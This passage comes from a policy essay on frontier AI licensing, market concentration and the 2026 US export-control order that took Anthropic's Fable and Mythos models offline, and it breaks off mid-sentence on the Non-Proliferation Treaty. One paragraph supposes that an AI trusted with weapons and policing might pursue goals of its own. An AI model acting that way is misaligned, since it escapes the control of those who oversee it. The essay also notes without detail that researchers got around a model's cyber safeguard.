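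Hadshar and Davidson also reject the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two projects can split the market and both make a profit. Governments can work with private companies through defence contracts without merging them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers a project shared between countries.

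One of their suggestions for keeping several projects safe is to require a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. That approval would be a licence to train, so their analysis is not a case against licensing. They prefer controlling several developers in this way to merging them.

### When everyone depends on the same model

Having few suppliers can also make ordinary failures worse. Vipra and Korinek warn that an error in one widely used model could spread to every product built on it, and might go unnoticed until it had affected much of the economy. An attacker who tampered with the model's training data could affect all those products too. The supplier could also cut off businesses that could not operate without it. Customers who used only Anthropic's most advanced models were briefly cut off in June 2026, when the US government suspended those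 models.

Suppose each model has a 1% chance a year of failing for a week. If every hospital uses the same model, there is a 1% chance a year that they all lose it at once. If five independent models each serve a fifth of the hospitals, the chance that at least one fails rises to 4.9%, but the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in ten billion. More suppliers therefore mean more frequent but much smaller failures, and hospitals with a working model can help the others. The advantage shrinks if all five suppliers use the same cloud company or train their models on the same faulty data.

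The argument for diversity does not apply to disasters from which nobody can recover. If one escaped model could cause such a disaster, four safe models would offer little protection unless they could help stop it. Diversity is therefore a stronger argument against concentration for people worried about outages and hidden errors than for people worried about human extinction.

### Which danger is larger

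The best number of developers depends on who is likely to cause the harm. Having fewer reduces the risk of accidents, which can hurt everyone wherever they happen, and gives criminals fewer places to steal or misuse a dangerous model. But it also makes abuse by the people who run AI companies or governments more dangerous, because there are fewer competitors to expose and resist it.

Concentration does not always reduce the danger of accidents. Vipra and Korinek point out that a few highly profitable companies would have more money for powerful models than a larger number of struggling ones. Those few companies could also dominate the supply of chips and skilled staff. If larger models are more dangerous, concentration could speed up dangerous development rather than slow it.

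Preventing abuse of power can also reduce the danger from AI itself. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and police work while removing many of the people who might notice a malfunction. If the AI had goals of its own, it would have an unusually good opportunity to pursue them.

Concentration is most likely to improve safety if someone outside the companies can control them. Having few developers makes inspection easier but punishment harder. If five companies offer similar models, a regulator can suspend one and its customers can move to the others. If hospitals, banks and the army all depend on a single company, suspending it might do more immediate harm than the violation, and the company would know that.

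## Can a licensing system be designed to limit concentration?

Legislators could offset most of the advantages that a licence gives incumbents, but no single remedy offsets them all. Public money can pay for a start-up's safety tests, for example, but it can't make a regulator decide sooner or a competitor rent out its chips.

A regulator also has its own reason to prefer a small industry. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell examined whether approval regulation suits frontier AI. As *Certified Safe* reports, they expected it to make developers test more, because a regulator is likely to demand more evidence before a product launches than a firm would require of itself. But they said the number of firms might be "so large as to defy manageability", and because AI's dangers are new, it is hard to list everything a developer must prove to show that a model is safe. Approval therefore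 suits AI best if few developers apply and the regulator understands the dangers.

### A detailed scheme for approval

*Certified Safe*, by Cole Salvador, proposes a scheme based mainly on the way the US government certifies aircraft. A new agency would oversee every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Before training, the developer would submit the model's design, a timetable, its safety and security measures, and forecasts of the model's capabilities at several points during training. During training, the agency would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. If the results satisfied the agency, it would issue a certificate setting out how the developer may release the model. The agency could still recall the model later.

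The subsidies and extra help that Salvador proposes would make licensing easier for small and new firms, but other parts of his scheme would make it harder. A board of experts would decide how closely to supervise each project, based partly on the developer's experience with the process and any novel features of the design. A first-time applicant with an unusual model would therefore get the closest supervision. It would also find it harder to forecast the model's capabilities, because it would have few earlier models to base the forecasts on. The developer would pay for unnecessary protection if its forecast was too high and risk a pause in training if it was too low. For a start-up that spends $200 million a month, a one-month pause could easily cost more than the subsidy.

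An unfamiliar design from an inexperienced firm may well deserve more scrutiny. A regulator that ignored experience would treat new and established firms more equally, but it would give up some safety.

### Paying for tests and deciding on time

Publicly funded testing is the obvious way to address fixed costs. The money could come from fees on the industry. Salvador reports that such fees supplied $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the FDA budgeted for medical product safety in 2024. If the fee were a share of revenue, a newcomer would pay very little. For example, if tests cost the agency $200 million a year and the developers it covers had a combined revenue of $100 billion, a fee of 0.2% would cover the tests, and a start-up with $50 million in revenue would owe $100,000.

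However, two or three developers might supply most of the agency's budget under such a fee, and they would expect it to listen to them. Salvador himself warns that industry fees could lead to regulatory capture. Funding the agency through taxes would avoid this, but a legislature can cut its budget at any time, and the longer waits for licenses would hurt the poorest applicants most.

Deadlines address delay directly, but they tend to lengthen after a disaster. A 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress extended the limit to 180 days. FDA review teams now have six to ten months.

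The consequence of the regulator missing a deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. If the model is approved automatically, an overworked agency will either let dangerous models through or reject applications it has had no time to study. If nothing happens, the deadline isn't binding. A law could allow one short extension, for reasons the agency must publish. It would also have to limit requests for more information, because an agency that can pause the deadline whenever it asks a question can delay a decision indefinitely.

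Meeting deadlines also requires enough qualified staff. According to Salvador, only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, while the US aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other experts. He suggests that the agency could save work by obtaining automated tests from developers it trusts, but then OpenAI or Google might design the tests their challengers have to pass.

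### Limiting the regulator's discretion

Published criteria would let a start-up estimate its chances of approval before it raised money. Under Salvador's scheme that estimate would be uncertain, because the agency would settle the list of requirements only during training. The agency could reduce this uncertainty by publishing each completed list, with trade secrets removed, as guidance for later applicants. Stern's study of medical devices suggests that such guidance can save applicants months.

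The tests should stay secret so that developers can't train for them, and Salvador wants the regulator to build up a private collection. The regulator could still publish the dangers it tests for, the standard a model has to meet, and its reasons for each decision.

A right of appeal helps only if the appeal is fast. A start-up that spends $200 million a month would spend $2.4 billion during a year in court, so it would probably run out of money before it won. A specialist panel with 30 days to decide would be more useful. The law should also let only the applicant appeal. Otherwise a leading developer could challenge a rival's approval just to delay its release.

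Expiry dates would prevent requirements that suit today's methods from staying in force after those methods are replaced. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, recommends such dates for future AI rules, and wants agencies to estimate how each rule would affect market entry. But every renewal gives the richest developers another chance to lobby, and investors can't be sure what will replace a rule that expires. A legislature could limit that uncertainty by letting the technical requirements expire while keeping the deadlines and the right of appeal permanent.

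### Choosing the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The agency could remove that reason by assigning evaluators at random from an approved list and paying them from a common fund. Anthropic's draft bill would forbid only fees that depend on the result, so a developer could still decline to rehire an evaluator that had failed its model.

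Random assignment works badly if there are few evaluators. If only three organisations can test models for biological weapons risks, and one has close ties to Anthropic, a rival has a one-in-three chance of being assigned to it. Excluding that evaluator would leave two and lengthen the queue. Using several evaluators for each model would make a biased verdict less likely, but would give more people access to the developer's secrets.

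### Access to computing power

Fair licensing procedures don't help a developer that can't get chips. Public computing would help, though mainly at an early stage. A programme that shared $500 million a year among ten firms would give each $50 million, or 2% of the cost of a $2.5 billion model. That amount might still help a small laboratory prove that its method works and attract investors.

A firm near the frontier would gain more if cloud companies had to serve all customers on equal terms, as Narechania and Sitaraman propose. Google, for example, could not charge a challenger more than it charges Anthropic. But this rule wouldn't increase the supply of chips during a shortage, and a supplier might favour its own laboratory in ways that outsiders can't see.

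Requiring the leading developers to sell access to their models would help firms that build products on those models, but it would leave those firms dependent on the leaders. Competition authorities could also stop Google or Meta from buying a promising rival. This would keep the rival independent, but some investors might not have backed it without the prospect of such a sale.

### A start-up at the threshold

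Suppose a start-up needs $2.5 billion to develop its first model above the threshold. If it can release the model, it has a one-in-four chance of becoming worth $14 billion to its investors, for an expected return of $3.5 billion. It spends $200 million a month while it waits for a decision, and a refusal comes only after it has spent the money.

Under a bare licence, the developer pays $60 million for outside tests and $15 million for its own work on the application, then waits six months. The regulator publishes no criteria, and the chance of refusal is one in five. Half of that risk is that the model really is too dangerous, and half is that the regulator wrongly rejects a safe one. The remedies are free tests, a two-month deadline, and published criteria with a fast appeal. For simplicity, the criteria and appeal are assumed to prevent all wrong refusals.

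| | No licence | Bare licence | Licence with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $2,500 million | $2,500 million | $2,500 million |
| Tests and application | None | $75 million | $15 million |
| Waiting | None | $1,200 million | $400 million |
| Total cost | $2,500 million | $3,775 million | $2,915 million |
| Chance of refusal | None | 20% | 10% |
| Expected return | $3,500 million | $2,800 million | $3,150 million |
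| Expected profit or loss | $1,000 million profit | $975 million loss | $235 million profit |

Investors would reject the start-up under the bare licence and back it under the improved one. Free tests alone would not be enough, because they save only $60 million. With free tests and the deadline, investors would still expect to lose $115 million if the chance of refusal stayed at one in five. Even with all the remedies, the investment would not be worthwhile if the wait exceeded about three months. The deadline therefore matters most, but decisions must also be predictable.

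The start-up still has to pay for its chips and engineers, prepare the application and get through two months without income from the new model. It also faces the remaining 10% risk of refusal, which no remedy should remove, because the licence is meant to stop dangerous models. Anthropic would also benefit from free tests and faster decisions, and it would keep the advantage of having older models to sell while it waits.

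### Liability and insurance

A government could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause, which would let the start-up release its model at once. Salvador doubts this would make frontier AI safe enough. Victims would struggle to prove negligence in such a poorly understood technology, and the worst disasters would cost more than any developer could pay. Courts are also unlikely to penalise a developer that follows normal industry practice, so developers would have little reason to invent better safeguards.

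Liability could favour small developers, since they can go bankrupt instead of paying in full. Compulsory insurance would correct this, but it would also let insurers decide which developers can operate. If an insurer put the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim at 1% for Google and 3% for an unknown start-up, it would have to charge Google at least $10 million a year and the start-up at least $30 million. An insurer that refused to cover the start-up would in effect be denying it a licence, probably without published criteria or an appeal.

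Insurers have withdrawn from uncertain markets before. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball recalls that in the 1980s many businesses, including makers of vaccines and aircraft, could not afford liability insurance and sometimes could not get it at all. He also expects liability to be a heavy burden on open-weight developers. A court could always find that keeping the weights private would have been safer, so these developers might have to pay damages no matter how careful they had been.

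### Regulating the firm

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers as organisations. They compare them with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Medicines change much less after approval, so regulating them product by product makes more sense. They suggest covering only developers above a threshold, such as $1 billion a year in AI research spending, and argue that a high enough threshold would reduce the pressure toward concentration.

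The start-up in the example spends $2.4 billion a year, so it would be covered well before it released its model, and it could at least predict this from its own budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what rules covered firms would face. If covered firms only had to report on their security and testing, the start-up could release its model without waiting, but if they needed a licence, its short record would count against it.

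### Private regulators

Ball's own proposal, published in April 2025, would have a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose to join one and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Competition between the bodies would keep compliance costs down, and one of them could specialise in open-weight models.

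Developers might all choose the most lenient certifying body. Ball responds that the commission could revoke that body's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection. But the commission might hesitate to do this to a body that had certified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If it did revoke the licence, a careful start-up certified by the same body could lose its protection because of somebody else's mistake, and would find it harder than Google to pay for the lawsuits.

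Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), one of Ball's main sources. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator but could choose between regulators and switch, so a start-up could avoid a slow or hostile one. Salvador objects that there are too few frontier developers to support a competitive market of regulators, and that private regulators would have little incentive to share what they learned. A regulator with only two clients would also struggle to discipline either, so the largest developers might gain influence over their regulators without keeping anyone out of the market.

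California has adopted a much weaker system through SB 813. According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, the bill's sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described an early version that would have given developers immunity from civil claims over models a private body had certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarised an early version that would have made courts presume the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature dropped these protections before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

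The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors to build or release a model. Those that do may pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. In a lawsuit, the audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case.

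The law should have little effect on concentration at first, because a start-up can ignore it. That could change if banks and hospitals started requiring an audit from a designated auditor. The working groups that advise on the standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, but the law doesn't reserve a place for a challenger. The agency must accept audits done for similar rules where practicable, which would spare small developers some duplicate costs.

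### A new agency with powers over competition

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They argue that laws aimed at a few frontier developers leave out the related markets for data, cloud computing, search and app stores. They also point out that the US government deregulated airlines, railways, banking and other industries from the late 1970s onward, and that many of these industries became more concentrated. Rejecting licensing would therefore not guarantee a competitive market.

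The main alternative to licensing in the United States has been improvised control by the president. The government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026, then lifted the restrictions within weeks, following informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. It also favours developers whose executives have access to the White House.

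A new agency could do more for the start-up than any other alternative, because the same officials could review the start-up's model and stop its cloud supplier from overcharging it. But the agency's aims would sometimes conflict. Its safety officials might welcome a merger that left fewer developers to watch, while its competition officials would want to block it. Firms would also have more to gain from capturing an agency with so much power. Ramzanali and Lenhart reject the idea that an industry body like FINRA could do the job alone, since FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency.

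Congress would also have to decide how to protect the agency from politicians and the industry. *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists this among the questions for researchers, along with whether a commission or a single director should run the agency. It also mentions Supreme Court decisions that have made it easier to challenge regulators in court. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, adds that Congress would have to separate the new agency's responsibilities from those of existing ones. It might take years of lawsuits to settle the agency's powers, so a start-up raising money in 2027 could hardly count on it.

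## What can a US licence do to users abroad?

Fair procedures protect the developers that apply for a licence, but not their customers in other countries, who aren't applicants. In June 2026 the US government required a licence for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and users around the world lost access to both the same night.

### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave it to organisations that would use it to repair their own systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the 12 launch partners and the next 40 or so software companies to join were all American. Foreign governments and businesses wanted access too. Anthropic gave the US government a list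 of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the government approved it.

Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a company matching that description when the government asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The US government was thus influencing which foreign users could access Mythos before it required a licence.

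On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June.

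The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed just after 5 p.m. in Washington. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard, the letter's main demand was that Anthropic obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or giving any foreign person access to it, wherever that person was. The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. By 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

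On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected companies and agencies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported on 3 July that it was still unclear when and how allied countries would get Anthropic's models. Anthropic had offered the European Union Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the order took it away within days.

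### Why Anthropic cut off Americans too

US export law covers technology as well as goods. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop particular sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing on Mondaq, calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

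The letter also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to the person's home country. On the government's theory, if a Brazilian engineer in Chicago on a work visa asks Fable a question, Anthropic has exported the model to Brazil. There would be no export if the engineer had a green card, which grants permanent residence.

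Anthropic could have blocked most users abroad by their internet addresses, but an address doesn't show whether someone in Chicago is Brazilian. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, so Anthropic would have had to rely on its business customers to check their own staff. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

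Officials knew that the models would have to come down. Axios reports that Dario Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising this, and that Lutnick replied that it was the goal.

### Is using a model an export?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis is novel and uncertain. The deemed-export rule applies when someone releases technology or source code. A person who queries Fable receives an answer but does not see the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

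The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. If enough answers can pass on much of a model's ability, giving someone access to the model starts to resemble transferring it. But Harvard Law Review points out that the rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

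One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence work for countries such as China and Russia. The order also covered people with no connection to that work, such as Canadian nurses, and the letter didn't explain how the provision applied to them.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority more plausible for some controls than for others. Export law fits model weights best, but Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. The law might also cover particular answers, such as those with information needed to build cyberattack tools. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls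 to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted the existing law went that far.

Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick did not say in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the weakness in Fable's safeguards allowed someone to operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws. Its later tests showed that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, nearly 80 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the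 government to lift the order, writing that it had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

The government may have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, partly because the list of Mythos users was growing. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had obtained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it. The administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order.

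Hoefer distinguishes two tests that a government could apply. It could restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. If Anthropic's account is right, a government using the first test would not have restricted Fable, since an adversary could have used Kimi instead. The second test is easier to apply and lets a government act before a dangerous ability spreads, but it would cover almost every frontier model. A foreign customer who knew which test Washington was using could at least guess which models were at risk of restriction.

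The talks did produce stronger safeguards. Axios reports that the government's testers rejected Anthropic's early changes as inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A well-run licensing agency might have obtained the same improvement before the release, without disconnecting anyone.

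### The request to OpenAI

In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Because the government issued no public order, OpenAI's foreign customers had even less to challenge than Anthropic's did.

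Companies had reason to comply with such requests. The executive order of 2 June that set up the voluntary testing scheme described earlier expressly created no mandatory licence. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questions how voluntary the scheme is when the government can impose export controls at the last minute. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the order.

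Ramzanali and Lenhart see both episodes as examples of what Meyer and Sitaraman call "presidential regulation", in which a president imposes economic rules directly, without a new law from Congress or the usual agency procedures. It is quick because fewer officials have to agree, and courts tend to defer when a president invokes national security or foreign affairs. Meyer and Sitaraman expect it to spread, partly because Congress is often deadlocked.

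The Anthropic case fits their criticism well, although a department signed the letter and cited a statute. Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, according to Axios. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed this letter and did not need to. The public learned the letter's wording only because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

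Some people who want stricter AI rules also disliked the method. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but that such decisions need protection from impulse and political favouritism. The companies wanted more predictability. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) cites a Politico report that executives who had welcomed deregulation were now asking for formal rules.

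### Reactions abroad

European politicians treated the order as a warning about dependence. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call". Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release.

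Other governments already wanted independence in AI before the Fable order. The European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen European chips, AI and cloud computing earlier in June, and Canada had published a strategy that promised more choice of AI tools the week before. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, says that 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own. The order gave supporters of these projects a much better argument, though it did not cause the projects themselves.

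Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of foreign internet users. President Obama assured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The US government later introduced safeguards for foreigners, but European courts still struck down two agreements on transatlantic data transfers. Kerry expects the Anthropic order to cause lasting distrust too, because it treated allies like adversaries.

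South Africa's TechCentral made a more basic complaint about the standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July. It argued that the plan might make American decisions more predictable but would give no African government a say in which models reach its market.

A nationality rule would be hard to enforce inside a large company. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian firm, will provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries under a partnership with Anthropic. If a future order allowed access only to citizens of some countries, the firm would have to separate employees by nationality, even those working on the same project.

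### Chips and models

The United States had tried to control access to AI abroad before, mainly through hardware. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy hardly any. Most other countries, including India, Kenya and Portugal, faced national import caps, although some trusted companies could exceed them.

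The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. That control would not have applied to someone in Nairobi using an American model online, because the weights would have stayed on the developer's servers.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, just before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation. Kenya and Portugal no longer faced a cap, but they had no say in removing it either.

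Rules from 2022 and 2023 still require licences for advanced chips bound for China and a number of other countries, and the department changes the details through new rules and private letters. HSF Kramer says that Nvidia received a letter in 2025 about sales to China. That year the government also allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, a model made for the Chinese market, which it had previously restricted. Anthropic criticised the reversal and asked for strong export controls on chips.

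| | AI Diffusion Rule | Fable and Mythos order |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Advanced chips and the weights of some models | Any access to two models |
| Who was restricted | Buyers in most countries, to different degrees | Every foreign person, including those in the United States |
| Notice | Published, with about four months before most duties applied | A private letter with immediate effect |
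| What existing users kept | The chips they had already bought | Nothing |

Control of an online model is therefore much more powerful in the short run than control of chips. If the US government blocks chip sales to a Portuguese data centre, the centre can keep using the chips it already has for years. When Anthropic disabled Fable, a Portuguese company that had built the model into its software had to change models that night. It could switch to an older Claude model, which the order did not affect, or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

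Chip controls may matter more in the long run than limits on access to US models. A customer can replace one online model with another, but a country without enough chips can't easily train or run its own. The two also reinforce each other, since chip controls reduce the number of foreign models that customers could switch to.

### Did the licence strengthen US firms?

In this case a licence requirement took power away from a US firm, whereas premise 4 of the objection holds that licensing moves power to such firms. Anthropic's immediate loss of revenue was probably modest, though. If Fable and Mythos would have brought in a tenth of its revenue, which had reached a rate of $30 billion a year by the spring, nineteen days without them would have cost about $156 million, or less if customers used its older models instead.

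The damage to confidence was potentially much greater. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and DW called the order a potentially major setback to that plan. Any business deciding whether to build on Claude had learned that it could lose the best version without notice. Still, Anthropic had the highest-ranked model in the world five months later, so the order did not end its lead.

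The American government gained more lasting influence over Anthropic. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work on standards for later models. The company also promised early access to its most important new models, staff to work with government testers, and significant computing power for government research. Some of this extended earlier cooperation, but Anthropic was negotiating from a weaker position while its newest products were offline.

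Power therefore moved from an American firm to the American state. Of the three senses of concentration, only control by one state clearly increased. American firms as a group may have lost market share if foreign customers became more interested in Chinese open models. The administration's own plan to spread American AI abroad also suffers if buyers expect sudden interruptions.

Foreign users had no formal part in the licensing decision. Under the letter, Anthropic would apply for a licence and officials in Washington would decide. A Korean company could ask Anthropic for help or complain to its own government. Allied governments raised the matter, and at the G7 summit in France that month they discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models. Such diplomacy helps G7 countries much more than others. Legion's lawsuit shows that an affected business can at least sue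 in an American court, though few small firms abroad could afford to.

### Would a statutory licence be different?

One improvised order shows what the US government can do, but it is weak evidence of how often a licensing agency would do it. The administration was also already fighting with the company involved. However, the request to OpenAI suggests that the government would have put pressure on other developers too.

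A statute could prevent much of what went wrong. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would give the developer a quick hearing and put a time limit on any suspension. With published criteria, Anthropic would have known in advance how strong its safeguards had to be. If the agency had tested Fable before its release, the disagreement might have delayed the model by two weeks, and no hospital would yet have depended on it.

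These protections would help foreign users indirectly, because they share the developer's interest in keeping a model available. But the right to a hearing would still belong to the developer. If Anthropic settled with the government by agreeing to stop serving its customers in Kenya, those customers would have nobody to argue for them.

Foreign users are safest when a restriction also cuts off Americans. A licence that applies to a model's release affects American and foreign users alike, so a regulator that suspends the model will hear from angry voters. An export licence is meant to affect only foreigners, but the June order also affected Americans because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart. This probably helped to end the order quickly. That protection may not last, because HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship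 and nationality. Once developers can reliably check nationality, the government could cut off foreign users without disrupting access for Americans.

A new licensing law would also leave existing powers in place unless Congress limited them. TechCentral points out that an administration could still use export controls against a model that had passed every test, and Anthropic itself says its draft bill would not change that. A customer abroad would then depend on two American decisions, one to license the model for release and another to keep letting foreigners use it.

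## Are international AI arrangements fair to smaller states?

When an American licensing decision cuts off a hospital in Nairobi, the hospital has no right to a hearing in Washington. An international agreement could give Kenya a say in such decisions, or at least limit what the US government may do. But an agreement can also bind weak states to rules that suit strong ones. Whether it treats a smaller state fairly depends on four tests:

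- Voice: can the state influence the rules before they bind it?
- Protection: do the rules reduce the danger from models that developers build elsewhere?
- Access: can its people use the technology and build on it, on terms that another government can't cancel at will?
- Cost: does it pay a share that fits its means and its part in causing the danger?

The tests can conflict. A treaty that kept dangerous models from everybody would protect Kenya but would also deny it their benefits.

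A smaller state here means one with no frontier developer and little influence over existing ones. France is borderline because it has Mistral and belongs to the EU and the G7. Singapore is rich and technically skilled, but has only about six million people and no frontier developer. Kenya has no frontier developer either, and its economy is roughly a twenty-fifth the size of France's.

### Why a smaller state might want strict licences

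Frontier models can do harm far from where developers trained them. Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that criminals can aim AI-written phishing messages at people in any country, and that someone could release an AI-designed pathogen anywhere. Kenya bears some of this risk but has no authority over OpenAI or Moonshot, so its best protection may be strict licensing in the developers' home countries.

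If the developer's country sets the licence alone, it will probably choose one that is too weak for everyone else. Suppose a stricter American licence would cost the United States $20 billion and reduce the expected damage from AI accidents worldwide by $100 billion. If Americans would have suffered 15% of that damage, they would gain $15 billion, which is less than the licence costs them. A government that counts only American interests would therefore reject the licence, and the rest of the world would miss out on $85 billion worth of protection.

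The same licence could still leave Kenya worse off, for example if Kenya's share of the avoided damage were $500 million but the licence delayed medical and farming tools worth $800 million to it. This would be especially likely if the licence stopped cheap open-weight models, because poorer users depend on them more.

Critics of strict licensing reply that smaller states would have to follow rules written for others, because officials test for the dangers that worry them. An American agency would probably check whether a model could attack American power stations, while Kenyan officials might worry more about fraud in Swahili against people who keep their savings on their phones. Kenya could refuse to admit a model that the Americans had approved, but the developer would hardly notice the lost sales. Singapore and Kenya have less bargaining power alone than France, which can rely on the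 EU, whose market is too large for most developers to abandon.

Both arguments can be right, because a state can benefit from a rule it had no part in writing. But the benefit may not last. American officials have no duty to consider Kenya when they revise a licence, and the June 2026 order showed that they can use a licence against foreign users.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two groups. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons for the time being because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to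 negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

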